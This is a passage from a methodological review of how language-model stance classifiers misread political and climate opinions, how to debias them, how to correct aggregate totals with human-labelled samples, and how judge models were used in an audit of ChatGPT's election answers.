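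#### From labels to findings about the media

Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on their data. It correctly labeled 75% of 200 test statements, compared with an estimated 71% for reliable human annotators, and confused "agree" and "disagree" in fewer than 9% of cases. They then applied it to 500,000 statements from the news.

When articles attributed opinions to well-known activists or sceptics, 37% of those opinions in left-leaning media and 38% in right-leaning media contradicted the source's public position. The researchers interpret this as a way of portraying opponents as hypocrites, as when an article says that Exxon knew fossil fuels would cause a climate crisis. But some of the contradictions may be classifier errors, because confusing "agree" with "disagree" makes an accurate attribution look like a contradiction. Checking a few hundred by hand would show how many are real.

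### Climate-Stance and the effect of five examples

Vaid and colleagues labelled 3,777 tweets from the weeks around COP25, the UN climate summit of December 2019. Their "favour" label includes expressions of concern about climate change, and their "against" label includes opposition to climate policies, so someone who worries about climate change but opposes a carbon tax fits both definitions.

The two annotators often disagreed about sarcasm, so the researchers labelled sarcastic tweets "ambiguous". A classifier that correctly identified a sarcastic tweet as sceptical would therefore be scored as wrong. Other labels are debatable too. One tweet marked "against" reads "You want to solve climate change, become an electrician", which could be sincere advice from someone who wants more solar panels.

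*Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open language models, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, on Climate-Stance and 24 other climate tasks. Their macro-F1 on Climate-Stance ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 with no examples in the prompt, and from 0.37 to 0.64 with five labelled examples. The average rose from 0.17 to 0.51, the largest gain on any task. The average gain across all 25 tasks was 0.09.

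A trivial baseline that always answers "favour" would get a macro-F1 of about 0.29. Without examples, only one of the nine models scored higher. Research on climate texts often lacks such comparisons. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies related to misleading corporate climate claims and found that only a minority compared their results with simple baselines.

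Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, 0.06, about what it would get by always answering "against". If the test set has the same mix of labels as the full dataset, a score this low means the model found at most about 14% of the supportive tweets. With five examples, its score rose to 0.56.

#### Are unclear labels the reason?

Unclear labels would explain much of this pattern. In Climate-Stance, "favour" means favouring the *prevention* of climate change. A model that treated climate change itself as the target could reasonably label a tweet expressing worry about it "against". A few examples would correct this error.

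Two other results support this explanation. Kurfalı and colleagues also had the models sort the same tweets by topic, using labels such as "disaster" and "politics". Five examples raised the average score on that task by only 0.04, so the tweets were probably not the main difficulty. Extra knowledge about climate did not help either. The two ClimateGPT models, built by training Llama 2 on climate texts, scored 0.01 to 0.10 lower on Climate-Stance than the original models.

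The examples might also have helped by showing that most tweets are in favour. But a model that learned only this would score about 0.29, and all nine scored higher.

A preference for particular label words is harder to rule out. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each label and chose the most probable one, rather than asking the model to write an answer. A model that assigned a high probability to the word "against" in any context would therefore overuse that label. Examples could also correct this.

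Kurfalı and colleagues attribute the gain to the specialised labels, but they did not test the possible causes separately. An auditor could start by adding full definitions to the prompt without any examples. If this produced most of the gain, unclear labels were the main problem. Replacing the label words with arbitrary letters would then show whether the words had an effect.

Even the improved scores don't show whether the models identify supporters and opponents equally well, and the choice of examples could affect this. Only 10% of the tweets are against, so five examples drawn at random would include no opposing tweet about 59% of the time. An auditor should include examples of every stance, repeat the test with several sets of examples and report recall for each stance. The test set has only about 35 opposing tweets, so a recall of 0.7 on them would be uncertain by about 15 points.

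### Sceptics counted as supporters, and the reverse

A classifier trained on mostly supportive posts may find support almost everywhere. Vaid and colleagues trained RoBERTa on their dataset of tweets and used it to label comments from four Reddit forums. In the resulting dataset, 95% of the comments were labelled as in favour, even though one of the forums was r/Climateskeptics.

The true share was probably much lower. On 329 comments that people had also labelled, the model was right only 61% of the time. If it also labelled about 95% of these "favour", at most about two-thirds were really in favour. Adding the model's own labels to its training data reduced macro-F1 from 0.34 to 0.31.

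Faulty reference labels can make a classifier seem to miss more sceptics than it does. The MultiClimate dataset pairs sentences from videos about climate change with images. *Two Stage Context Learning with Large Language Models for Multimodal Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Kabde and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of its labels. One sentence marked "oppose" comes from a talk by a NASA climate adviser and begins "It is a global problem felt on local scales". A classifier that labelled it supportive would appear to have missed a sceptic. Before reporting low recall for sceptics, an auditor should read the posts that the classifier supposedly missed.

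Memes add another difficulty, because people often share them to mock them. Zhou and colleagues labelled the stance of each meme's creator. More than a third of their sceptical memes came from r/TheRightCantMeme, a forum where people post right-wing memes to ridicule them. These labels may be right for the creators, but anyone who used them to measure posters' opinions would count many critics of climate scepticism as sceptics.

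The word "hoax" can also mislead a classifier, because some people bring up the hoax claim to make fun of it. Only about 76% of the memes that questioned whether people were telling the truth about climate change were sceptical. An auditor can collect posts that mention a hoax from both sides and compare the classifier's recall on each.

Zhou and colleagues tested two small models that can read images, LLaVA and Molmo. Without captions written by people, neither reached the 81% accuracy of always answering "convinced". With these captions, LLaVA reached 87%, but the captions explained what each meme meant, which is part of what a classifier has to work out. LLaVA did worse on the 33 ironic memes (79%) and the 14 memes featuring campaign groups (50%), though these samples are small. Newer models may do much better, and an auditor should test them without human captions if that is how they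 will be used.

### Testing for partisan skew on a climate policy

No English-language computer science preprint appears to have measured whether stance classifiers misread one political side more than the other on a climate policy such as carbon pricing, wind farms, heat pumps or net zero. Climate-Eval has a net-zero task, but the task is to identify whether an organisation has set a target, not whether an author supports one.

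The closest studies don't measure stance on climate policy. Bittencourt, Varde and Lal (2024), in *Opinion Mining on Offshore Wind Energy for Environmental Engineering*, analysed the sentiment of social media posts about wind farms off New Jersey, so a cheerful post about the cancellation of a wind farm could count as a positive reaction. *The Infrastructure Divide* measured stance towards data centres and checked its labels against those of two human reviewers. The model's average agreement with them was above 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.786 between the reviewers. That is reassuring about overall accuracy, but it doesn't show how well the model would classify stance on climate policy.

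A direct test would adapt the four-group design described earlier to one policy, such as a national carbon tax, with supporters and opponents from both political sides. The prompt should describe the tax and make clear that a post about climate change isn't necessarily about the tax. The prompt that Ceron and colleagues used for policy stances is useful here because it separates whether a text discusses the policy from what position it takes, and specifies that a related topic does not count.

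The auditor should also record why opponents object. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) offers a starting point, with separate categories for denying that warming is happening, denying that humans cause it, and arguing that solutions are harmful or unnecessary. It allows only one category per comment, but an audit should allow several because people often give more than one reason. The audit would also need a category for people who think a policy is too weak.

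These invented results show why the reasons matter:

| Group (300 posts each) | Recall |
|---|---|
| Left, supports the tax | 0.84 |
| Right, supports the tax | 0.76 |
| Right, opposes the tax and doubts climate change | 0.82 |
| Right, opposes the tax but accepts climate change | 0.60 |
| Left, opposes the tax as too weak | 0.58 |

If the auditor combined the two groups of right-leaning opponents, their recall would be 0.71, compared with 0.58 for left-leaning opponents, and the classifier would seem to favour the right by 13 points. But among opponents who accept climate change, the gap is only 2 points, well within the margin of error of about 8. The classifier is probably treating concern about climate change as support for the tax. The 8-point gap among supporters is larger than its margin of error of about 6, so it needs a separate explanation.

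The auditor can check for this confusion by asking the classifier, in separate requests, for each author's stance on climate change and on the tax. If human annotators give 65% of posts the same label for both targets and the classifier does so for 90%, the classifier is relying too much on one stance to infer the other.

Kotte cautions that the underuse of "against" on abortion may not extend to other political subjects. Reversing the target to "repealing the carbon tax" would show whether the classifier also underuses "against" here. The auditor should also repeat the test on a policy that draws more of its support from the right, such as building nuclear power stations in the United States. If the classifier misses right-leaning supporters of both policies, it more likely has a general difficulty with right-leaning authors than a problem specific to the tax.

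The test would need new posts for each country and language, because the climate datasets described here, unlike the ActEU texts, are in English, and slang differs between countries. In Germany, for example, opponents of a 2023 law on replacing gas and oil boilers called it the "Heiz-Hammer" (heating hammer), which a classifier could easily misread as the name of a tool.

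## Reducing skew and correcting the totals

When an audit finds a skew, anyone who acts on individual posts needs better labels and so has to change the classifier. A researcher who publishes only totals can keep the labels and estimate the error in the totals from a sample of posts labeled by people. Correcting totals is more reliable, because it works even when nobody knows why the classifier is skewed.

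### Warnings, examples and roles in the prompt

The simplest fix is a warning in the prompt. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* tested two such warnings with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. One said that a text's sentiment may not match its author's attitude and shouldn't be the only basis for the label. The other told the model to judge from the text alone and ignore its own attitude to the target.

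Neither warning reduced bias much. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the warning about tone changed the tone bias score by between −3.4 and +2.8 points, and made it worse in four of them. The warning about prior attitude lowered target bias (RStd averaged over the targets) in five of the six, but never by more than 2.9 points. Changes for individual targets were sometimes larger. For LLaMA-2 on SemEval, this warning lowered RStd from 24 to 15 points for feminism but raised it from 15 to 26 for atheism, so an auditor who checked only feminism would have concluded that the warning worked. The results fit those of Vallejo Vera and Driggers, whose models kept using party names after being told to ignore them, and of Ng and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from a prompt to consider political bias first.

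Worked examples had larger effects, but not always good ones. The researchers added four labelled posts to the prompt, each with an explanation written by GPT-4. The table gives target bias in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Plain prompt | Warning about prior attitude | Four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | GPT-3.5 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 13.5 |
| SemEval | LLaMA-2 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 27.6 |
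| P-Stance | GPT-3.5 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| P-Stance | LLaMA-2 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 8.4 |
| VAST | LLaMA-2 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The examples cut GPT-3.5's score on VAST from 28.4 to 8.4 and raised its F1 from 50 to 70. They also raised LLaMA-2's score on SemEval from 17.6 to 27.6, with an increase for each of the five targets. The VAST improvement is less certain because the paper prints 8.4 in two places and 18.4 in two others. The paper also seems to treat all the VAST topics as one group, in which case the score measures how even recall was overall and gives little information about preferences on particular topics.

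Giving the model a neutral political role may make its labels less accurate. In the small sentiment test described earlier, Debevc and colleagues found that even a centrist role lowered accuracy by about 3 points compared with no role. Averaging the labels from a left-wing and a right-wing role would help only if the two roles' errors were equal and opposite on each topic, and the test showed no such pattern.

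### FACTUAL, a second model that corrects the first

The main proposal in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* is a system called FACTUAL, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small model to correct its answers. The researchers treat the language model's output as an unbiased judgement distorted by a bias:

P(observed label) = P(unbiased label) × P(bias)

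If the bias were the same for every post, a fixed correction could divide it out. It varies with a post's tone and target, however, so the small model has to learn a correction for each post. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2 receives the post, the target and four worked examples, and returns a label with its reasons.
2. RoBERTa receives the post along with that label and those reasons, and outputs a corrected label.
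3. During training, RoBERTa adjusts until its output matches the human labels.
4. It also trains on copies of the posts that GPT-3.5 has rewritten. Some copies use different words and emotions but keep the stance, while others change as little as possible to reverse it.

Take the earlier post that greeted the end of the carbon tax with cakes all round. A reworded copy and a reversed copy might read:

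> About time. That miserable carbon tax is finally gone and I can afford to heat the house.

> Lovely news this morning! The carbon tax is safe and my heating bill will just have to cope. Cakes all round.

The first copy has a grumpy tone and still opposes the tax, while the second keeps the original's cheerful tone but supports the tax. Training rewards RoBERTa for keeping the label "against" on the first and penalises it for keeping that label on the second, which makes tone a poor predictor of stance.

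The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the results on SemEval for targets included in the training data, with F1 out of 100 and bias in percentage points.

| Version | GPT-3.5: F1 | Tone bias | Target bias | LLaMA-2: F1 | Tone bias | Target bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no correction | 73.3 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 68.0 | 27.5 | 27.6 |
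| Correction, no rewritten posts | 70.4 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 71.6 | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Correction with reversed posts only | 74.1 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 71.3 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| Correction with reworded posts only | 71.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 69.4 | 10.7 | 14.8 |
| Full FACTUAL | 76.2 | 11.3 | 7.7 | 73.8 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

Without any rewritten posts, the correction made GPT-3.5 less biased but also less accurate. The reworded posts reduced tone bias the most, and the reversed ones improved accuracy the most. The pattern was less clear on VAST, where GPT-3.5's tone bias was 17 points with no rewritten posts, 22 or 26 with only one kind, and 13 with both. The paper's P-Stance results for the same experiment are identical to its SemEval figures, which must be a copying error, so they provide no further evidence.

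Rewriting posts mattered most for the climate target, where GPT-3.5's F1 was 80.1 with the full system and 62.9 without the rewritten posts. Only 15 climate tweets in the training data oppose the target, compared with 212 in favour, so rewriting the supportive ones to reverse their stance probably produced most of the opposing examples RoBERTa learned from.

The researchers also trained a small version of LLaMA-2 directly on the labelled posts. Its F1 on SemEval was 72.7, about a point below FACTUAL's, but its target bias was 25.1 points, compared with 5.5 for FACTUAL. A developer who compared only the F1 scores would have missed the large difference in bias.

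FACTUAL needs labelled posts, and it may not help with targets absent from its training data. When it was tested on such targets, GPT-3.5's average F1 on SemEval rose by only 1 point, and its score fell from 75.2 to 71.0 on climate change and from 72.8 to 68.8 on abortion. Three researchers checked 500 rewritten posts and found that about 11% of the reversals did not follow the instruction, so some of the training labels were wrong. On P-Stance, FACTUAL reduced GPT-3.5's tone bias only from 22.8 to 16.0 points, which still leaves an average gap of 32 points between recall for supporters and for opponents within each tone.

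The system made the labels less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Across three versions of the prompt, GPT-3.5's F1 ranged from 65 to 73 without the correction and from 74 to 76 with it. RStd doesn't measure the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning authors, so it is unknown whether the system narrows it.

### Training a classifier to use the target

Teams that train their own classifier can tackle shortcuts during training. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and Qin, 2022) describes a classifier built on BERT, a small language model, that had learned which words tend to go with "against" and applied that label without taking the target into account. It correctly labelled a tweet mocking Hillary Clinton's deleted emails as against her, but it also labelled the tweet "against" when the target was feminism or atheism.

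Their method, CRAB, scores each post twice and subtracts:

Corrected score = score from text and target − score from text alone

Suppose a classifier that uses both text and target scores an angry post in favour of a carbon tax 2.0 for "against" and 1.5 for "favour". Using the text alone, it scores the post 1.6 for "against" and 0.4 for "favour". Subtracting the text-only scores leaves 0.4 for "against" and 1.1 for "favour", so the label changes to "favour", which is correct.

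The subtraction can also remove real evidence of the stance, since that evidence is in the author's words. CRAB therefore discourages the text-only part from learning whether the post mentions the target or takes any position on it. Ideally, the subtraction then removes only the shortcuts.

CRAB raised F1 on the usual SemEval test from 69.2 to 71.5. On tweets about Trump, who was not a target in the training data, it raised F1 from 28.1 to 40.8. On negated targets, it raised F1 only from 17.4 to 18.0, so a classifier of this kind would be poorly suited to the reversed-target tests described earlier. Some general-purpose methods for removing shortcuts substantially lowered F1 on the usual test, in the worst case to 61.7.

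*Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection* makes altered copies of each post instead. It blanks out some of the words unrelated to the target (about a fifth worked best for tweets), uses another model to fill the gaps, and labels the results with a classifier. Training then makes the internal representations of copies with the same stance more similar and those of copies with different stances less similar. F1 on SemEval was 68.3, compared with 62.4 for a standard BERT classifier. Simply adding the altered copies to the training data gave 67.2, so most of the gain seems to come from having more examples.

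It is unclear whether this method reduces bias. The paper reports F1 but no direct measure of skew, and F1 can rise while a skew persists. The classifier that labels the altered copies learned from the original posts, so it may also pass its own skew on to the new training data. The experiments for both methods used BERT and English texts, so the gains may not carry over to current models.

### Hiding names and parties

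A model can't use a party name that it never receives. Replacing the name is therefore more dependable than an instruction to ignore it:

> We in [party] want an asylum system that is fair and orderly.

After this change, every version of a post in a swap test is identical, so the classifier will pass whether or not its labels are right. A more useful check is to run the classifier on labelled posts with and without the names, to see whether removing them improves recall on each side. Accuracy is likely to fall most on vague statements, since the party may have been the only clue to their meaning.

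Hiding the target is much riskier. Yuan and colleagues trained one BERT classifier without showing it the target. On the usual test it did almost as well as the version that saw the target, with an F1 of 67.8 against 69.2, because the same shortcuts worked on both the training and test tweets. On the new tweets about Trump it scored 11.4 against 28.1. A placeholder such as "politician A" still gives the classifier a target but removes background knowledge about him. For example, a reader would need to know that politician A is Trump to tell that a tweet siding with Univision opposes him.

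For most uses, it makes sense to hide the author's party and keep the target's name. The content of a post can still reveal the author's politics, as it did in the posts by Spanish party leaders.

### Working back from known error rates

Correcting a total starts from the formula that linked reported support to recall. In the example of 2,000 posts, the classifier reported 58.5% support when the true figure was 55%. Rearranging the formula gives:

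True support = (reported support − (1 − recall for against)) / (recall for favour + recall for against − 1)

With recalls of 0.9 and 0.8, this is (0.585 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.55, which is exactly right.

The method requires recall values that apply to the posts being counted. Suppose the classifier is worse at recognising right-leaning opponents, with a recall of 0.6 instead of 0.8. It then counts 280 of the 700 as supporters, and reported support rises to 65.5%. An auditor who measured recall only on left-leaning posts would correct this to (0.655 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.65, which is still 10 points too high and only half a point below the uncorrected figure.

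The table shows estimated support with different error rates.

| Error rates used | Left | Right | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as reported) | 76% | 55% | 65.5% |
| From left-leaning posts only | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| From both sides pooled | 74% | 36% | 55% |
| From each side separately | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| True support | 80% | 30% | 55% |

Pooled rates give the right total here but shrink the gap between the sides from 50 points to 39. They also give the wrong total if the mix of authors changes. If right-leaning authors later wrote three-quarters of the posts, true support would be 42.5%, but the pooled correction would give 45%.

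Correcting each side separately solves both problems if recall varies only with party, but it may also vary with tone, dialect or platform. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) object to error-rate corrections because such corrections need an accurate model of how the errors arise, which social scientists rarely have.

Division also widens the margin of error on the reported figure. Dividing by 0.7 makes it about 1.4 times as large, and dividing by 0.5, as for the right-leaning posts, doubles it. Uncertainty about the recalls adds to this.

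### Correcting with a random sample

The auditor can have people label a random sample of the posts being counted, then measure how far off the classifier's total is within that sample. This avoids the need to model the errors.

Suppose the classifier labels 65.5% of 100,000 posts "favour". In a random sample of 500, it gives that label to 328 posts and people give it to 276. The classifier has overcounted supporters in the sample by 52 posts, or 10.4 points. Subtracting this from 65.5% gives a corrected total of 55.1%. This correction doesn't require knowing which posts the classifier misread, or why.

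Prediction-powered inference is a general version of this idea, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended from averages to regressions and other statistics. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula for an average with an adjustable weight, λ:

Estimate = λ × (average classifier label in the unlabelled posts) + average in the sample of (human label − λ × classifier label)

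Here a "favour" label counts as 1 and any other label counts as 0. Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is skewed. With a well-chosen λ, it is also at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

The classifier adds more precision when it is more accurate. In the example, 500 human labels alone would give a margin of error of 4.4 points. Adding the classifier with λ at 1 lowers the margin to 4.0 points, and the best value of λ, about 0.6, lowers it to 3.6. Reaching 3.6 with human labels alone would take roughly 740 of them, so the gain is useful but modest. If the classifier's recall were 0.95 for both stances, the margin would be about 2 points.

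Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, applies the same logic to regressions, such as one used to test whether support differs by party. They show why this is needed with a simulation in which the classifier's labels were 90% accurate. When they treated those labels as correct, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The method first trains a model on the human-labelled posts to predict the human label from the classifier's label and other information, such as the author's party. It predicts each post with a version of the model that did not train on that post. Every post then gets a corrected value. For a post that nobody labelled, this is just the prediction. For a post in the human sample, it is:

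Corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

If a post had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, a prediction of 0.7 and a human label of "against" (0), its corrected value would be 0.7 + (0 − 0.7) / 0.01 = −69.3. This value isn't meaningful for the post alone, because the post also represents about 99 others that nobody checked. Over the whole collection, the prediction errors cancel on average. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected values instead of the labels.

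Because the formula divides by the chance of selection, the auditor doesn't have to sample all posts at the same rate. If an earlier test found that the classifier often misclassifies right-leaning opponents, people could label 1 in 50 right-leaning posts and 1 in 200 left-leaning ones. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label. Confident labels still need some chance of a human check, because they can be wrong.

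### What the sample has to be like

These methods require no assumptions about the classifier, but every post in the total must have had a known, non-zero chance of selection. The four-group test set described earlier doesn't qualify if it includes posts found by searching for slogans, because the chance that the search would find a supporter who used none is unknown. Auditors therefore need a separate random sample to correct the totals.

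A sample from last year or from another platform doesn't qualify either. Egami and colleagues rule out cases where the texts of interest aren't available during labelling. A monthly tracker of support for a carbon tax would therefore need new human labels every month. If five annotators each labelled 500 posts at 20 seconds a post, the work would take about 14 hours in total.

Much smaller samples are possible but not very informative. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), design-based supervised learning with 25 human labels produced intervals that contained the true value more than 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks. If these were the usual 95% intervals, 86% is below the intended rate. The intervals would also be wide, since 25 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for a share near one half.

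The other assumption is that the annotators do not tend to misread one side's posts. The corrected total estimates what they would have reported had they labelled every post, so it would include any such error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a second round of checking. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's.

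The expert has to see some of the posts the coders agree on, because two coders can make the same mistake. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia comments, the method's typical error was 10 to 17% lower than with expert labels alone when the coders' labels were informative, and the confidence intervals remained reliable. The method still assumes that the expert is right. For political posts, a panel drawn from both sides would be a safer final judge than one person, though it could not correct a misreading that both sides share.

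### Checking the result with other models

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers often run a second language model to see whether the result holds. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* scored American news programmes with GPT-4o, then repeated the scoring on 10,000 episodes with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok gave more extreme scores, Gemini and DeepSeek gave more central ones, and Llama gave slightly more liberal ones. The main findings held with all five models, including the finding that Fox News leaned further right than MSNBC leaned left.

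This is good evidence that the findings don't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. It is much weaker evidence that the labels are free of skew, because models trained on similar text and given the same prompt may make the same mistakes. If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they all mislabel the same posts, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and all five models agree on every wrong label.

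The study's comparison with human coders shows a skew that agreement between models could miss. On 250 segments, GPT-4o found 79% of those that reinforced Republican viewpoints but only 62% of those that reinforced Democratic ones. It found 75% of the segments that were negative about Democratic viewpoints and 61% of those that were negative about Republican ones. The human check of the other four models covered the overall partisanship score, so it doesn't show whether they missed the same segments.

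The uneven recall affects one of the study's main results, that Fox reinforced Republican viewpoints in 70% of its segments while MSNBC reinforced Democratic ones in 39%. Multiplying each share by precision and dividing by recall gives corrected figures of 79% and 54%. The gap shrinks from about 30 points to 25, so the finding probably holds. The correction is approximate because the 250 segments were not a simple random sample of either channel and the published shares came from smaller models trained on GPT-4o's labels.

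The researchers also used design-based supervised learning to recheck which features are associated with a conservative score. On the scale from 0 to 100, the effect of reinforcing Republican viewpoints rose from 17 to 21 points, and the effect of reinforcing Democratic ones rose from 10 to 11 points in the liberal direction. A small link between inflammatory language and conservative scores was no longer distinguishable from zero. With only 250 human-coded segments, the corrected estimates were far less precise, and the standard error for the Republican effect grew from 0.2 to 2.8 points. The researchers acknowledge that their coders might share the liberal bias that some studies attribute to GPT models. Using coders with different politics would test for this better than adding a sixth model.

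Several models can still help an auditor choose which posts people should label. Posts on which the models disagree are often ambiguous, so people can label a larger share of them. People should also label some of the posts on which all the models agree, because a mistake that every model makes will appear only there.

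## When the labels are published or acted on

A researcher who corrects a total usually knows how the classifier went wrong, but a minister reading a consultation summary or a voter reading that chatbots are neutral sees only the result. For such readers, an audit has to show what the labels mean, how well they were tested and whether the published finding would still hold given the classifier's errors.

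### Sorting responses to public consultations

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that uses language models to sort the responses. The official record, *Consult*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a model that first classifies each response's stance, deciding whether it agrees or disagrees with the proposal. Consult then groups the responses by that label, finds themes in each group, rewords the themes neutrally and matches responses to them. The record suggests that officials could use the tool to see how many people agreed or disagreed with a policy change.

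To test the tool, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference labels. GPT-4o matched the senior adviser on about 85% of the stances, a rate similar to that of the two advisers. The record does not show how many of the errors were on supporters and how many were on opponents. Suppose 180 of 600 responses support a proposal and 420 oppose it. At 85% accuracy, 90 responses would be mislabelled. If all 90 were supporters counted as opponents, reported support would fall from 30% to 15%, and if all 90 were opponents counted as supporters, it would rise to 45%.

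The tool's software page, Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder*, says this step analyses "the emotional tone and position of each response". Analysing the two together makes it easier to confuse tone with stance, the problem described earlier. The page also advises users not to use the software for critical purposes yet.

Many consultations ask people to tick "agree" or "disagree" before explaining their answer. An auditor can check for skew without hiring annotators by comparing the model's label for each explanation with the box that person ticked, then calculating recall for each side. Some people tick the wrong box or write something that reveals no position, so the auditor should read a sample of the mismatches.

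#### What the later evaluations tested

Later evaluations focused on themes. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and reported an average F1 of 0.76. They describe the tool's ranking of themes as near-identical to the reviewers', but in their own example the two most common themes changed places. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the reviewers counted them 250 and 329 times. The report doesn't name the themes. If A had been a reason to support regulation and B a reason to oppose it, the tool would have ranked the supporting reason first, while the reviewers ranked the opposing one first.

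A much larger test covered a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) gives an F1 of 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. This does not establish that Consult was more reliable than people, because the reviewers edited Consult's answers instead of starting from a blank form, which could have drawn them towards its choices. The scores may also rest on different lists of themes, because policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the two rounds of review.

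For responses from an organised campaign, Consult's F1 was 0.42 to 0.46 in the first round, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was about 0.48. In the second round, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The themes may have improved, or the reviewer may have accepted most of the answers Consult displayed. Having a few people label the same responses without seeing Consult's answers would distinguish between these explanations.

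The evaluation checked for bias only by disability status. F1 was reassuringly similar for people who reported a disability or health condition (0.819) and those who did not (0.815). The evaluation did not compare supporters of the benefit changes with opponents.

The Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, has a similar tool that assigns a theme when a majority of several models agree on it. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, an evaluation found the tool systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. Among other safeguards, the department leaves demographic details out of the prompts and has people review the list of themes. These steps are sensible, but a model can misread slang even without demographic details, and reviewing the list of themes won't reveal whether the model assigned responses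 to the wrong ones.

#### Campaigns and copied text

The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence on water regulation in England and Wales, about 96% of them through four campaigns. One campaign supplied 970 responses based on a single template, which the Commission considered separately. If a classifier gave the wrong label to such a template, it would repeat the error for every copy. An auditor should therefore check each template by hand and count it as one text when calculating margins of error.

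The Commission used Consult for its thematic analysis. Its methodology section says an evaluation of both themes and sentiment found "a high level of alignment", but gives no figures. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives some figures for the themes and says the tool helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

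That announcement compares two figures that measure different things. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two answers is easier than matching one. A third group that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time could match at least one of them up to 77.5% of the time. The F1 scores in the announcement's notes are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

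### Charts of public opinion

Newsrooms can make similar mistakes with much simpler tools. EBU Spotlight's *Sentiment analysis for investigators*, a tutorial from the European Broadcasting Union, teaches journalists to score the tone of texts in Python and chart the "divergence" in public debate. It warns that automated tools may misinterpret regional slang and lead to false reporting. Even if the tone scores are perfect, they can mislead readers who treat them as a measure of support.

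Suppose 400 of 1,000 posts support a carbon tax and 600 oppose it. While the tax is in force, 300 supporters and 150 opponents write positively, so 45% of the posts are positive. The government then scraps the tax, and nobody changes their mind about it. Now 100 supporters and 450 opponents write positively, so the positive share rises to 55%. A chart of that share labelled "support for the carbon tax" would show a 10-point rise in the week the tax ended.

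A newsroom that wants to report support should therefore use a stance classifier and name the target on the chart. It should also publish the number of posts labelled "neither" and the results of a check against human labels. The television-news study described earlier published such a check, so readers can estimate how much its model's uneven recall affected the findings.

### When one model judges another

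Researchers who test chatbots for political slant often collect more replies than people could read, so they use a judge model to label them. The judge is a stance classifier, and its errors can be mistaken for political slant in the chatbot. How much these errors matter depends on the size of the finding and on whether they affect both sides of a comparison equally.

#### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT

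The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from a Princeton University audit carried out just before the US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. They asked every question through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Typical questions were where the candidates stood on corruption and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

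Two judge models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received the four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones used memory.

Switching memory on changed the slant by about 0.1 points more than repeating the question did. On average, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.08 points. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

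Many kinds of judge error would not undermine this result. If a judge rated every answer half a point too far towards the Republicans, the difference between memory on and memory off would stay the same. Random errors would increase the average gap between any two answers, but the researchers subtracted the gap between answers given under the same setting, which should remove most of that effect.

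Errors that occur only when memory is on are a greater concern. Personalised answers might mention a user's job or worries, and a judge could mistake this for political slant. If this mistake moved the scores of 8% of personalised answers by one point towards the user's party, it would be enough to produce the 0.08-point shift. Using judges from different companies protects against a quirk of one model, but both judges could make this mistake.

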